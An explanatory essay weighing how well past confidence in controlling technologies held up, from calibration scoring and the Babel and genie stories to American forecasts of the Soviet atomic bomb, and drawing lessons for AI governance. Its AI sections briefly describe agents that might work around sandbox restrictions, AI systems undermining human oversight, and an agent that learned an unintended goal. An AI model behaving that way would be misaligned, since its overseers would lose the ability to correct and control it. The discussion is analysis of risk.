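# How reliable past confidence in controlling powerful technologies has been, and what that says about AI

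## What it means to control a technology, and how confidence can be checked

People who build, own or regulate powerful technologies often say that they can control them. Governments have expected to keep a weapon secret, engineers have vouched for reactors and spacecraft, and laboratories have trusted their seals. Some were right and others were badly wrong. Governments and companies now make similar claims about artificial intelligence (AI), so it matters how often such claims have been right.

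People disagree about whether technologies can be controlled. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, said in an interview, Roland Berger's *AI and society*, "The whole historical drift of technology is that it has never been contained." Stone tools, fire, printing and electricity all spread. But in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, lists many technologies that states and firms delayed, dropped or never built, including nuclear-powered aircraft and radiological weapons. "Never" is too strong even on Suleyman's own evidence. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), he acknowledges that governments banned CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, partly because cheaper and safer substitutes existed. Settling the disagreement requires a definition of control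 and a way to score claims to have it.

### Control, containment and restraint

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to influence how a system behaves, including adjusting or halting it when it does something unwanted. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not foregone conclusions. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because the win was luck. A clean record therefore does not show that owners were in control if no thief ever tried to rob their store of dangerous material, or if their badly run plant escaped disaster by luck.

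Anyone who claims that "we" can control a technology also needs to specify who "we" are, whether a single government or a larger group. When the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the United States lost control over who possessed the weapon but kept control of its own bombs, while the Soviet government gained some control.

Governance means the laws, treaties, institutions and company rules that people use to steer how others build and use a technology. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* advises governments to get ahead of problems, but this is difficult. Suleyman (2025) points out in *From the Page* that Alan Turing and Gordon Moore, two pioneers of computing, could not have predicted social media or cyberattacks. This difficulty is usually called the Collingridge dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge. While a technology is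 young, people could easily change its course but cannot yet see why they should. By the time the need is apparent, according to the restatement in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), control has become costly and difficult.

Containment means keeping a dangerous thing, or the knowledge and materials to make it, inside chosen limits. Suleyman uses the word more loosely, for a set of technical, social and legal guardrails, and warns against picturing a "magic box" that seals a technology away. His version is close to governance, and it is harder to judge whether it has succeeded than whether a virus has left a building. Proliferation is the spread of a technology to more states, groups or people, which follows when containment of the knowledge or materials fails.

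Restraint is a decision to delay, limit or give up a technology that one could have pursued. Abandoning something that would never have worked does not count as restraint. Maas concedes that motives are often hard to separate, since cost, doubts about feasibility, bureaucratic disputes and real worry about risk can all lead to a programme being cancelled.

### Four things people have been confident about

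Claims to control a technology come in four kinds, which fail for different reasons and leave different traces.

One claim about controlling a technology is that a secret or monopoly will last. After 1945, some American officials expected to have the atomic bomb to themselves for far longer than the four years they got. Whether such a claim holds depends on what rivals can steal or work out for themselves, which the owner of the secret usually cannot see. The claim is easier to check later because it comes with a date.

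Confidence in a machine such as the space shuttle can be checked against its public record of flights and failures. NASA's managers thought the loss of a shuttle very unlikely before Challenger broke up in 1986. The hazards were physical or came from the organisation's habits, and nobody was trying to defeat the managers.

People may also be confident that a dangerous thing will stay enclosed. In 1978, a medical photographer who worked above a laboratory that held smallpox virus in Birmingham, England, died of the disease. The case was conspicuous because smallpox had stopped circulating in nature. An escape of a common germ may look like an ordinary outbreak, so a laboratory's record of no known escapes is weaker evidence of safety than an airline's record of no crashes.

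Lastly, people trust that the parties to an agreement will keep it. The states that agreed in 1987 to phase out CFCs expected one another to comply, and they largely did. A violation of such an agreement may go undetected because a government is hiding it.

A good record with one kind of claim is not evidence about the others. For example, we cannot use decades of safe flying to predict whether a rival will honour a treaty.

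### Calibration

Psychologists' standard test of confidence is calibration. *Calibration of Probabilities*, a 1976 review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips for the US defence research agency, calls a person calibrated if, over the long run, the share of their claims that are true at each level of confidence equals that level. For example, nine in ten of the statements that a calibrated person makes with 90% confidence are true. Overconfident people are right less often than their confidence implies, and underconfident people are right more often.

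Suppose an official makes ten claims, each with 90% confidence, and six prove true. If the official were well calibrated, we would expect about nine to be true, so the gap is 30 percentage points. Bad luck is unlikely to explain it, because if each claim had a 90% chance of being true and the claims were independent, four or more would fail only about 1.3% of the time. The independence condition matters because ten officials who all repeat one intelligence estimate have made something closer to a single claim.

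The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. The official's six true claims each scored (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the four false ones each scored (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for an average of 0.33. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split such a score into parts. Here, 0.24 comes from the mixture of true and false claims (0.6 × 0.4), and 0.09 is the penalty for poor calibration, (0.9 − 0.6)². A third part, resolution, would have lowered the score if the official had given higher probabilities to the claims that held than to those that failed. It is zero because every claim got the same probability. An official who had said "60%" ten times would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.24, but would not have helped anyone identify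 the four false claims.

Historical figures seldom gave percentages. They said that something was impossible, or safe, or would take a generation. Lichtenstein and colleagues list "Our alarm system is foolproof" among statements that express a probability, and a person who says that is surely claiming more than 90%. Turning words into numbers takes judgment, and sometimes a range is fairer than a single figure. The rule also applies to people who were certain that a technology would run out of control. If they were wrong, that counts as an error just as a complacent official's mistake does.

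### Which past cases to count

To estimate the odds in a new case, people look at how often similar cases went well. The set of similar cases is called the reference class, and the estimate can depend on which class they choose. Hájek (2007) notes in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that one can classify the same event in several ways, and that its probability can change with the classification. He argues that this problem affects nearly every account of what probability is. For example, most of the states that considered building nuclear weapons gave up, so restraint looks normal for that class. But all five permanent members of the UN Security Council built them. Both counts are accurate, yet someone asking whether a great power would forgo a decisive technology will get opposite answers from the two classes.

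Much of the writing on AI draws its comparisons from the early atomic years. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, describes how researchers treat that period as a stand-in for the arrival of much more powerful AI. Researchers could instead use software security or the regulation of medicines, which have different records.

A selection effect is an error that arises because some kinds of case are more likely to be recorded or remembered than others. If people make 100 claims of control, each with 90% confidence, and 90 of them hold, their confidence was perfectly calibrated. But suppose books and newspapers cover all ten failures and only ten of the successes, because uneventful successes are not news. A reader who relies on this coverage will conclude that half of such claims fail.

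Maas thinks a similar bias affects the record of restraint. People remember new weapons and failed arms control, but tend to forget technologies that were proposed and never built. In a later comment on a research forum, Maas said the working list had about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. Many still needed proper investigation, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many there may be. Records can also make control look better than it was, because laboratories may not report escapes, governments conceal treaty breaches, and the military classifies near misses. In the extreme case, a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so no surviving history can include one.

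### What control would mean for advanced AI

Advanced AI here means systems at least as capable as the strongest models of 2026, including any that surpass human experts. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using computers and other tools, often with little human oversight. Each of the four kinds of confidence has a counterpart for such systems, though it differs a good deal from the original.

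Keeping an AI model secret, or keeping a monopoly on it, mostly means protecting a file. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and for the largest openly published models these take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the option of restraining AI, estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. A rival who copies the file avoids the cost of training, and one who cannot copy it can wait, because better methods keep cutting the computing power needed to reach a given ability. Estimates of the reduction range from 3 to 60 times a year, so the requirement would fall to a hundredth in somewhere between fourteen months and a little over four years. However, a handful of factories make nearly all the high-end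 chips, which gives governments a point of control that they lack for most software.

A machine fails when a part breaks or its design is bad, but an AI system can fail with every part working if it learned the wrong goal. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but was not the one its developers intended. Confidence that an AI system will not fail therefore has to cover what it learned as well as whether it runs. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses "loss of control" for this kind of failure, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system's behaviour.

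Sandboxing, a close equivalent of enclosure, restricts a system's ability to affect the outside world, for example by cutting its internet access. Unlike a virus in a freezer, an AI agent may look for a way around the restriction if that serves its task. People may also lift the restriction themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists deliberate human decisions to release highly agentic systems as one way AI could come to operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it.

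An agreement on AI would need a way for rivals to check on one another. Barnett describes one in which states ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict some research and let other states verify all of it. The main difficulty is proving compliance. A state might delete a dangerous model and still be unable to convince its rivals that no copy survived, whereas inspectors can at least watch a missile being dismantled.

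Passive loss of control falls outside all four. Bengio and colleagues use the term for people coming to rely on AI for so many important decisions that they gradually lose control, and distinguish it from active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. Passive loss can happen without a leaked secret or a broken treaty. Hardly anyone makes a dated claim that it will not happen, so there are few claims to score.

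### What would count as evidence of reliable confidence

A claim is useful for checking confidence if it was made before the outcome, is definite enough to be wrong, and concerns something that people other than the claimant can verify. One claim isn't enough. The check needs many reasonably independent claims, gathered by a rule that ignores how they turned out, such as taking every forecast in a set of archives or every laboratory of a certain type over a certain period. If the claims made with 90% confidence come true about nine times in ten, the confidence was reliable. Weather forecasters come close to this ideal because they issue probabilities daily and learn the result the next morning, but nobody who promises to control a new weapon gets that kind of practice.

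Claims about rare disasters are even harder to check. After 300 trials without an accident, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the accident rate is below about 1% per trial. Such a record falls far short of supporting a claim that the rate is one in a million, so that claim has to rest on reasoning about how the technology works.

A single famous failure usually proves little. Lichtenstein and colleagues note that if someone gives a proposition a probability of 0.7 and it turns out false, that alone does not invalidate the judgment. A calibrated speaker who makes ten independent claims with 90% confidence will be wrong at least once about 65% of the time. A failure counts for more when the speaker claimed more confidence. Suppose engineers put the chance of a breakdown at one in 10,000 per use, and the machine breaks within its first 20 uses. If their estimate were right, the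 probability of this would be about 0.2%. If the true rate were one in 100, it would be about 18%, some ninety times as high. The breakdown is then strong evidence against their estimate, but it does not show how often engineers in general get such estimates wrong.

A failure also does not settle whether control is possible. Auditors, co-pilots and pharmacists are all meant to catch other people's mistakes, and all have sometimes failed to. At Tenerife, where two airliners collided on a runway in 1977, a captain did not listen to his co-pilot. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on accountability in AI, argues that institutions built such checks, saw them fail, and redesigned them to account for the failures. Accident rates from before a redesign describe the old system. Aviation could learn this way because the rest of the industry survived each crash, however terrible, and could study it.

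## The Tower of Babel, the genie in the bottle and famous quotations

People who argue about controlling technology often cite a story or quotation before an accident rate. They use the Tower of Babel to warn about overreach, the genie out of the bottle to describe a release that nobody can undo, and the "unsinkable" Titanic to argue that experts are too sure of themselves. The originals often differ from the popular versions, and some support the opposite point.

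### Babel

*Genesis 11:1–9* begins with everyone on earth speaking one language. The people settle on a plain in Shinar, an old name for Babylonia, learn to bake bricks, and decide to build a city and a tower "with its top in the heavens". They want to make a name for themselves, for fear of being scattered over the earth. God comes down to look and says that this is only the beginning and that "nothing that they propose to do will now be impossible for them." God then confuses their language and scatters them, and they stop building the city.

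The builders in these verses never lose control of the tower. The bricks hold, the builders cooperate, and the work stops only because God intervenes, apparently because it is going too well. The project does bring about the dispersal it was meant to prevent, but the tower does not fall. Bible Odyssey's *The Tower of Babel*, a scholarly overview, notes that readers often add the tower's destruction themselves, and that the text mentions it only twice, in passing.

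The tower's fall comes from a later retelling, *The Book of Jubilees*, a Jewish work from about the second century BCE. In it, the builders say they will climb to heaven, and they work for 43 years. God confuses their languages, then sends a wind that tips the tower over, and names it Collapse. Genesis has neither the assault on heaven nor the fall, the two features that best suit a parable about runaway ambition.

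Most Jewish and Christian interpreters have nonetheless read the story as God's punishment of human pride. In 2007 Theodore Hiebert, an Old Testament scholar at McCormick Theological Seminary, argued that it explains where the world's languages and cultures came from. According to *Is the Tower of Babel wobbling?* in The Christian Century, he treats the tower's top in the sky as a Near Eastern idiom for great height. The Hebrew verb translated as "confuse" literally means "mix", as in a recipe. Unlike the stories before the Flood, the Babel story names neither a sin nor a punishment from God. *Linguistic incommensurability at the tower of Babel* (Hughes, 2025) quotes Hiebert's summary that "people desire uniformity and God desires diversity".

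Other scholars soon published replies defending the older reading. Ron Hendel of the University of California, Berkeley, told the Christian Century that the story is about the origin of cultures but also about hubris. In his view, God reverses the builders' aims one by one, and the story mocks the greatness of Babylon. Others doubt that we can tell what the builders did wrong. A writer for OUPblog argues that the tower's height can hardly have been the problem, because God had to come down to see it.

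The dispute over how to read the Babel story matters to theologians, but it has little bearing on the question of control. On either reading, the builders' technology works and none of them claims anything about keeping it safe. As a lesson about technology, the story is better read as one in which an outside power halts a project.

Pope Leo XIV uses Babel in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical (a formal letter on church teaching) about AI, alongside the biblical account of Nehemiah, who led the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls. According to The Pillar's *'Magnifica humanitas'*, a reader's guide, Leo contrasts the tower with a city that people build in cooperation with God, and stresses that Jerusalem's rebirth did not come from one man's initiative. A Vatican summary describes the choice as whether technology and progress alone should guide civilisation or whether they should serve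 human dignity. Leo's warning is more about uniformity and domination than about machines that escape their makers, so it could apply even to a company or government that kept perfect control of its AI systems.

### The fisherman and the jinni

When people say that the genie is out of the bottle, they mean that nobody can put it back, but in the *Arabian Nights* tale a poor fisherman does. He hauls up a jar that bears King Solomon's seal and opens it, releasing a jinni, a spirit whom Solomon had shut inside for rebelling. In one English translation, *The Story of the Fisherman*, the man tells the jinni that Solomon has been dead for 1,800 years. The jinni explains that for the first few centuries it vowed to reward whoever freed it. When nobody came, it vowed to kill its rescuer but let him choose how to die.

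In *The Story Of The Fisherman Continued*, the fisherman outwits the jinni by asking how it ever fit in the bottle, which would not hold even its hand or foot. The jinni goes back inside to show him, and he shuts the lid. When it begs for mercy and swears to help him, he lets it out again. It keeps its word and leads him to a pond of strange fish, for which the sultan pays him well.

The fisherman releases the jinni by accident, recaptures it, and then releases it again under an agreement that the jinni keeps. Optimists can cite the tale as easily as pessimists can. The *Disneyland* television series animated it in a 1957 episode, *Our Friend the Atom*, as a metaphor for harnessing nuclear power. But the fisherman succeeds because he is cleverer than the jinni, and nobody can assume that people will be cleverer than an AI system that surpasses human experts.

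The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, used the tale of the genie in the bottle at least four times between 1949 and 1964, and its moral changed with where he ended the story. In a 1949 essay that Vice quotes, he warned that the genie would not willingly go back in the bottle. Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, advised anyone who finds a genie in a bottle to leave it there. In a 1960 article in the journal *Science*, he ended the story at the genie's vow to kill whoever freed it. In his 1964 book, *God and Golem, Inc.*, the fisherman tricks the genie back into the jar, throws it into the sea and lives happily ever after, without releasing the genie again.

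### Wishes that come true to the letter

Writers on technology also use the genie as a servant who grants a wish exactly as its master worded it. The worry here is that the machine will do precisely what someone asked, rather than that it will get loose. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, illustrated this with "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A father wishes on a magic paw for £200. Soon afterwards a man from the factory where his son works arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. In the 1964 book Wiener drew the moral that if magic gives you anything, "it grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for".

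A learning machine adjusts its behaviour to raise a score that somebody has chosen, and it ignores whatever the score leaves out. Wiener imagined a bottle factory run by a computer for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner by making far more bottles than he can sell. He also imagined a machine that learns nuclear strategy from war games and wins on points while sacrificing the country's survival. People usually avoid such results by watching how a plan is going and changing course. They can't do this if the machine acts too fast for them to follow, or if they cannot inspect it until it has finished. They then have to state the goal correctly at the start, which people are bad at.

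Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice illustrates how that chance can be lost. A boy orders a broom to fetch water but has forgotten the spell to stop it. Wiener pointed out that if the boy had needed to look the spell up in his master's books, he might have drowned before he found it. The sorcerer, however, could have controlled the broom all along, and he stops it as soon as he comes home.

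Wiener also cited a real example, a checkers (draughts) program by IBM's Arthur Samuel that improved by playing. After 10 to 20 hours, such programs could beat the person who wrote them, and Wiener concluded that they had escaped "the completely effective control" of their maker. The loss of control was limited, since Samuel could have switched the computer off at any moment. But the example is stronger evidence than the stories, because it showed that a programmer may be unable to foresee what a learning program will do, which many people at the time denied.

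### "Nobody can uninvent it"

People often use the genie saying as shorthand for the argument that because nobody can uninvent a technology, nobody can control it. They have applied this argument to nuclear weapons and now apply it to AI. The full argument needs five premises.

1. People know how to make the technology.
2. Nobody can erase that knowledge.
3. Anyone with the knowledge can make the technology.
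4. If people can make it, sooner or later someone will.
5. Once someone has made it, nobody can control it.

Knowledge of how to build a technology is almost impossible to erase from printed books and copied files, although practical skills fade when nobody uses them. That knowledge alone may not be enough to build it. The basic physics of the atomic bomb is in textbooks, but a state that wants one also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce and which inspectors look for. The scarcity of specialised chips is a similar obstacle for AI, though it hinders training a model far more than running a stolen copy.

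David Barash, an American evolutionary biologist who has written against nuclear weapons, disputes the inference that because people can make a technology, they will. He argues that people abandon technologies even though they still know how to make them. CFCs are a good example. Any chemist can look up how to make them, but manufacturers largely stopped after governments agreed to phase them out.

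One such case is enough to refute the argument as a general rule. But it does not show whether people will give up something they still find useful, since many technologies disappear because a better one comes along, and the makers of CFCs had substitutes to sell. Barash's reply holds for nuclear weapons only if their owners can be persuaded that the weapons do little for them, and the governments that keep them evidently think otherwise. Anyone applying it to advanced AI would have to explain why people would give up systems they want, or what they would use instead.

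The number of holdouts the world can tolerate also matters. A ban on CFCs can succeed despite a few illegal factories, which slow the recovery of the ozone layer without preventing it. The same level of restraint would not be enough for a technology with which any one user could cause a catastrophe. If 100 independent groups were able to build it and each had a 99% chance of holding back, the chance that at least one went ahead would be about 63%.

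The last premise rests on a confusion between containing knowledge and governing its use. The recipe for dynamite has been public since the nineteenth century, and governments still decide who may buy the explosive. "Nobody can uninvent it" is a good reason to doubt plans that depend on secrecy, but licensing, inspection and agreements between states can work even when people know how to build the technology.

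### The "unsinkable" ship

A quotation is evidence of overconfidence only if someone actually said it, said it before the outcome, and meant roughly what people now take it to mean. The claim that people called the Titanic unsinkable passes this test in part. In 1911 a British trade magazine, *The Shipbuilder*, described the Titanic and its sister ship, the Olympic, as "practically unsinkable", because the captain could close the watertight doors between compartments with a switch. Retellings usually omit the word "practically". Philip Franklin, vice-president of the shipping group that owned the Titanic, made one of the plainest statements when he told reporters in New York on the morning of 15 April 1912 that he believed the ship was unsinkable. He did not yet know that it had sunk a few hours earlier.

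The confidence had some basis in engineering. The Titanic could stay afloat with its first four compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened more than four. A British cruiser had rammed the Olympic in September 1911 and flooded two of its compartments, and the ship got back to port under its own power. The builders had seen the design survive the kind of accident they had planned for. Wiener wrote in 1964 that failsafe devices are useful against dangers that engineers understand, but of very little value against dangers they have not recognised.

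Hardly anyone quotes *The Shipbuilder* on the Olympic, which carried passengers until 1935, because collections of foolish predictions start from the wrecks. The third ship of the class, the Britannic, sank in 1916 after an explosion that investigators blamed on a mine. A fair test of the magazine's judgment would count all three ships, and preferably every other liner that journalists of the time praised in similar terms.

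### The Surgeon General who declared victory

Writers on antibiotic resistance and new diseases have long quoted William Stewart, US Surgeon General from 1965 to 1969, as declaring that it was time to "close the book on infectious diseases" and that the war against them was won. Spellberg and Taylor-Blake (2013), in *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart*, searched for the source and concluded that he never said it. They traced the legend to a conference in 1989, two decades after he left office. The remark would have been a clear example of misplaced confidence, because doctors first reported AIDS little more than a decade after his term. Shortly before his death in 2008, Stewart could not remember whether he had ever made it, and *The Lancet* printed it in his obituary.

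Spellberg and Taylor-Blake also found verifiable sources in which other academics expressed the belief, and they advise writers to quote those people instead. So there was real complacency about infectious disease, but Stewart's supposed remark is not evidence of it. The misattribution also shows a problem with counting quotations to measure past confidence. In *On a medical misattribution* (2013), Taylor-Blake notes that members of the public had embraced the line as a supreme example of scientific hubris. The false quotation lasted more than twenty years among specialists because it made their point so well. Few people have a similar motive to invent a remark by an official who worried and turned out to be right, so errors of this kind tend to make the past look more overconfident than it was.

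### How far stories and quotations count as evidence

The psychologist Steven Pinker lists Pandora, Faust, the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein alongside the population bomb and the Y2K bug, the computer failure that people feared at the turn of the millennium. He argues that such stories can always find a worried or fascinated audience. If he is right, their popularity has little to do with how often machines get out of hand. Storytellers would write about the apprentice's broom flooding the house whether real inventions escaped control one time in five or one time in a million, because losing control makes a better story than keeping it. Evidence should change an estimate only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under another. These stories are about equally likely either way, so hearing them should not change anyone's estimate of how often inventions escape control.

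Picking out the forecasters who were right produces a similar error. Wiener's warning about machines that follow their instructions too literally has held up well, and people who worry about AI often cite it. But in the same book he called overpopulation "by far the most serious danger confronting mankind". The world's population has more than doubled since then, without the worldwide famine that many people expected. His record on dangers is mixed, and people mostly quote the warnings that proved right.

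Stories are much better evidence of which worries recur. Long before computers, people imagined releasing something by accident, starting a process they could not stop, and getting a wish in a form they would never have chosen. An engineer could reasonably turn these worries into questions about a new system, such as whether its operators know how to stop it and would have time to do so. The questions would be incomplete, because the genie and the broom carry out the order their master gave. None of these tales covers a system that learned the wrong goal, as the coin-collecting agent that Bengio and colleagues describe did.

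## Forecasts about who would get the atomic bomb

Dated forecasts are easier to score than stories and quotations, and some of the best documented concern the atomic bomb. The United States tested the first one in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August, and Americans immediately began to ask how long they would be the only ones to have it. The answer affected how quickly to send troops home and how urgently to seek international control of atomic energy, which the United States proposed in 1946 under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, years before most American officials expected. By the early 1960s the worry was that many countries would get the bomb, and President Kennedy spoke of a world with up to 25 nuclear powers, compared with the nine that exist today.

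### Guesses from two years to never

General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime Manhattan Project that built the American bomb, gave three different forecasts in the autumn of 1945 of how long another country would need to build one, according to the historian of science Michael Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?* In September Groves told the War Department that the Soviets would need three years for the science and five for the industrial problems if they made a major effort, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that a country starting from scratch would need 5 to 20 years. In November he told the Senate it would take 15 to 20 years, and more likely 20.

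Many of the scientists gave shorter estimates. Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, told Congress that it might take six years. In a 1946 article, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz considered each country's motives, scientists, industry and access to uranium, and estimated five years. Others came closer. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, describes a June 1945 report in which a committee of Manhattan Project scientists under James Franck estimated that the Soviets would need three or four years at most. The chemist Irving Langmuir told the Senate that they would need only three.

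Some people became more relaxed as the Soviet test approached. In May 1948 Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, expected the Soviets to need at least four more years and said he would not be surprised if they had no bomb before 1970. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote that April that they would not succeed "for a long time to come". When a lawyer read this back to him in 1954, he called it "a bad guess". President Truman thought the Soviets would never manage it.

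Converted into calendar dates, the main forecasts compare with the test of August 1949 as follows.

| Forecaster | Made in | Expected first Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck committee | June 1945 | mid-1948 to mid-1949 | 2 to 14 months too early |
| Groves (peacetime pace) | September 1945 | 1952 to 1955 | 3 to 6 years too late |
| Groves | October 1945 | 1950 to 1965 | 1 to 16 years too late |
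| Szilard | October 1945 | 1951 | 2 years too late |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Langmuir | late 1945 | late 1948 | 9 months too early |
| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | 1951 | 2 years too late |
| CIA's predecessor | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | 4 months to 4 years too late |
| Compton | May 1948 | 1952 or later | nearly 3 years too late, or more |
| CIA | July 1948 to August 1949 | mid-1953 | nearly 4 years too late |

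None of the ranges contains the true date, not even Groves's October range, which was 15 years wide. Most of the forecasts were too late, and the two that were too early missed by only months.

The forecasts in the table may be unrepresentative, because historians picked out those that came from important people or were strikingly worded. For the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), however, historians have the whole series of estimates.

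### How the CIA got it wrong

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), a study by one of the agency's historians, traces the forecasts made by analysts at the CIA and the office that preceded it. In October 1946 they thought the Soviets would probably be able to produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 they doubted it could happen before 1953 and were "almost certain" it could not happen before 1951. From July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

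Houghton found one more memorandum, dated 20 September 1949, in which analysts still gave mid-1953 as their estimate for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviets had tested their bomb three weeks earlier. American aircraft had picked up radioactive dust, and nearly all the experts studying it had already concluded that it came from a bomb. Truman announced the test three days after the memorandum.

The analysts admitted in 1946 that their estimate was educated guesswork, but their range of dates was too narrow to allow for surprises. As they did more work, they moved towards the later end of that range, which was already too late. The reports mostly repeated one another, so they count as one or two forecasts rather than half a dozen.

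The analysts' first problem was a lack of direct evidence. The Soviet security police ran the bomb programme deep inside the country, where the United States had no agents. Most of the analysts were physicists and engineers, and they had hoped to follow Soviet work through published papers. When the papers stopped, the analysts tried to work out what the programme could achieve from the materials it would need.

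Analysts believed that they had "bottled the Soviet nuclear genie", in Steury's phrase, by limiting the Soviet supply of uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed no rich deposits in the Soviet Union, where the ore was often only 1 or 2% uranium. The best foreign ore was 50% or more, and Groves had been buying it up with the British through the Combined Development Trust. Gordin says that the trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) puts the American and British share of high-grade ore at about 90%. From 1946 the United States also restricted exports of any equipment that might help the Soviets process uranium.

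The analysts then assumed that the Soviets would follow the American timetable. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one American scientists had started in December 1942. The Americans had needed about two years and seven months to get from that reactor to a bomb. Adding the same interval to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit". The Soviets tested their first bomb four months before that date.

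The American timetable was a good guide to the Soviet pace. Soviet scientists started their first reactor in December 1946 and tested a bomb two years and eight months later, almost exactly the American interval. The analysts were wrong about how far along the Soviets already were. They were also wrong to treat the American pace as the worst case, which led them to think a slower Soviet pace, and a bomb in 1953, more likely.

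Analysts had a good clue about how far the Soviets had got. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the factory had begun to make very pure calcium and send it to the Soviet Union. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Pure calcium can be used to extract uranium metal from its ore, and nobody had any other use for so much of it. In mid-1947 an informant supplied shipping papers for three rail wagons bound for a uranium plant near Moscow. Analysts calculated that the calcium could produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

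The calcium pointed to a large programme, but the surveys implied that the Soviets did not have enough uranium for one. The analysts wrote in June 1947 that the estimated reserves could not support a project of the size the calcium suggested, and that the programme was probably going badly. They could have concluded instead that the surveys had missed some uranium. The surveys deserved much less trust, because hardly anyone had looked for uranium before the war, when it had few uses beyond making a yellow pigment. By 1946 the Soviets were mining poor but usable deposits in the Urals.

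In mid-1948 the CIA told the president that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than it had supposed, but it did not change its estimate of when the Soviets would have their first bomb. Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked on the problem at the time, blamed hubris. Steury suggests that analysts trained as scientists may have been more comfortable with hard data than with informants' reports. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, also describes nuclear work as marginal in an office preoccupied with Soviet intentions in general. None of the office's roughly 80 formal estimates from 1946 to 1949 dealt solely with the Soviet bomb.

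The forecasts also made their own errors harder to correct. Houghton argues that because officials thought they had years to spare, they were slow to rebuild the atomic intelligence service they had broken up after the war. So the next estimates rested on evidence as thin as before.

### Why knowing more secrets did not help

Gordin finds that the people with the most access to secret information tended to expect the longest delay. Groves, the clearest case, was one of the few people who knew about the uranium monopoly, and he knew better than anyone how much industry the American bomb had required.

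Groves had also asked the companies that built his factories. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes their answers. A DuPont official told him in May 1945 that the Soviets would not "live long enough to build one of these things", meaning a plutonium plant like the American one at Hanford. A few days later DuPont's president told a committee of senior officials that the Soviets would need at least four or five years, assuming they had the plans. An executive from Union Carbide thought they would need ten years to build a plant like his company's, which enriched uranium by forcing it as a gas through millions of delicate barriers. In 1948 Groves wrote that the Soviets could not build a bomb within a decade even if the United States had sent them complete blueprints.

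Houghton calls this mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival will do things the way you did. The Soviets did not need to copy every American factory. Their first bomb used plutonium, so the barriers that worried Union Carbide did not delay it. The estimate by DuPont's president for a plutonium plant was much more relevant and fairly accurate. The Soviets had both a plant and a bomb four years and three months after his estimate.

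Groves was right about many of the obstacles. According to Gordin, the shortage of uranium and the state of Soviet industry slowed the programme more than the physics did. But Groves did not account for Stalin's power to put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population and to strip factories from Central and Eastern Europe to supply it. Contempt for Soviet abilities also contributed to the misjudgment. The physicist Herbert York recalled a joke that Americans need not fear a Soviet bomb smuggled in a suitcase, because the Soviets would first have to invent the suitcase.

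Gordin's pattern has exceptions. Bethe had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, and 300 of the laboratory's scientists signed a memorandum in September 1945 saying that other countries would need only "a few years" to build a bomb. These people knew many secrets about the bomb's design. They probably knew less about uranium supplies and factory construction, and many had met Soviet physicists before the war and respected them. The longest forecasts came from people who knew how hard the industrial work had been and doubted that the Soviets could do it.

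Gordin also found that "five years" remained a popular answer. People who said it in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, counting from the later date. The dates in the CIA's 1948 estimate fit both ways of counting, because mid-1950 was about five years after the first bombs and mid-1953 was about five years after the estimate.

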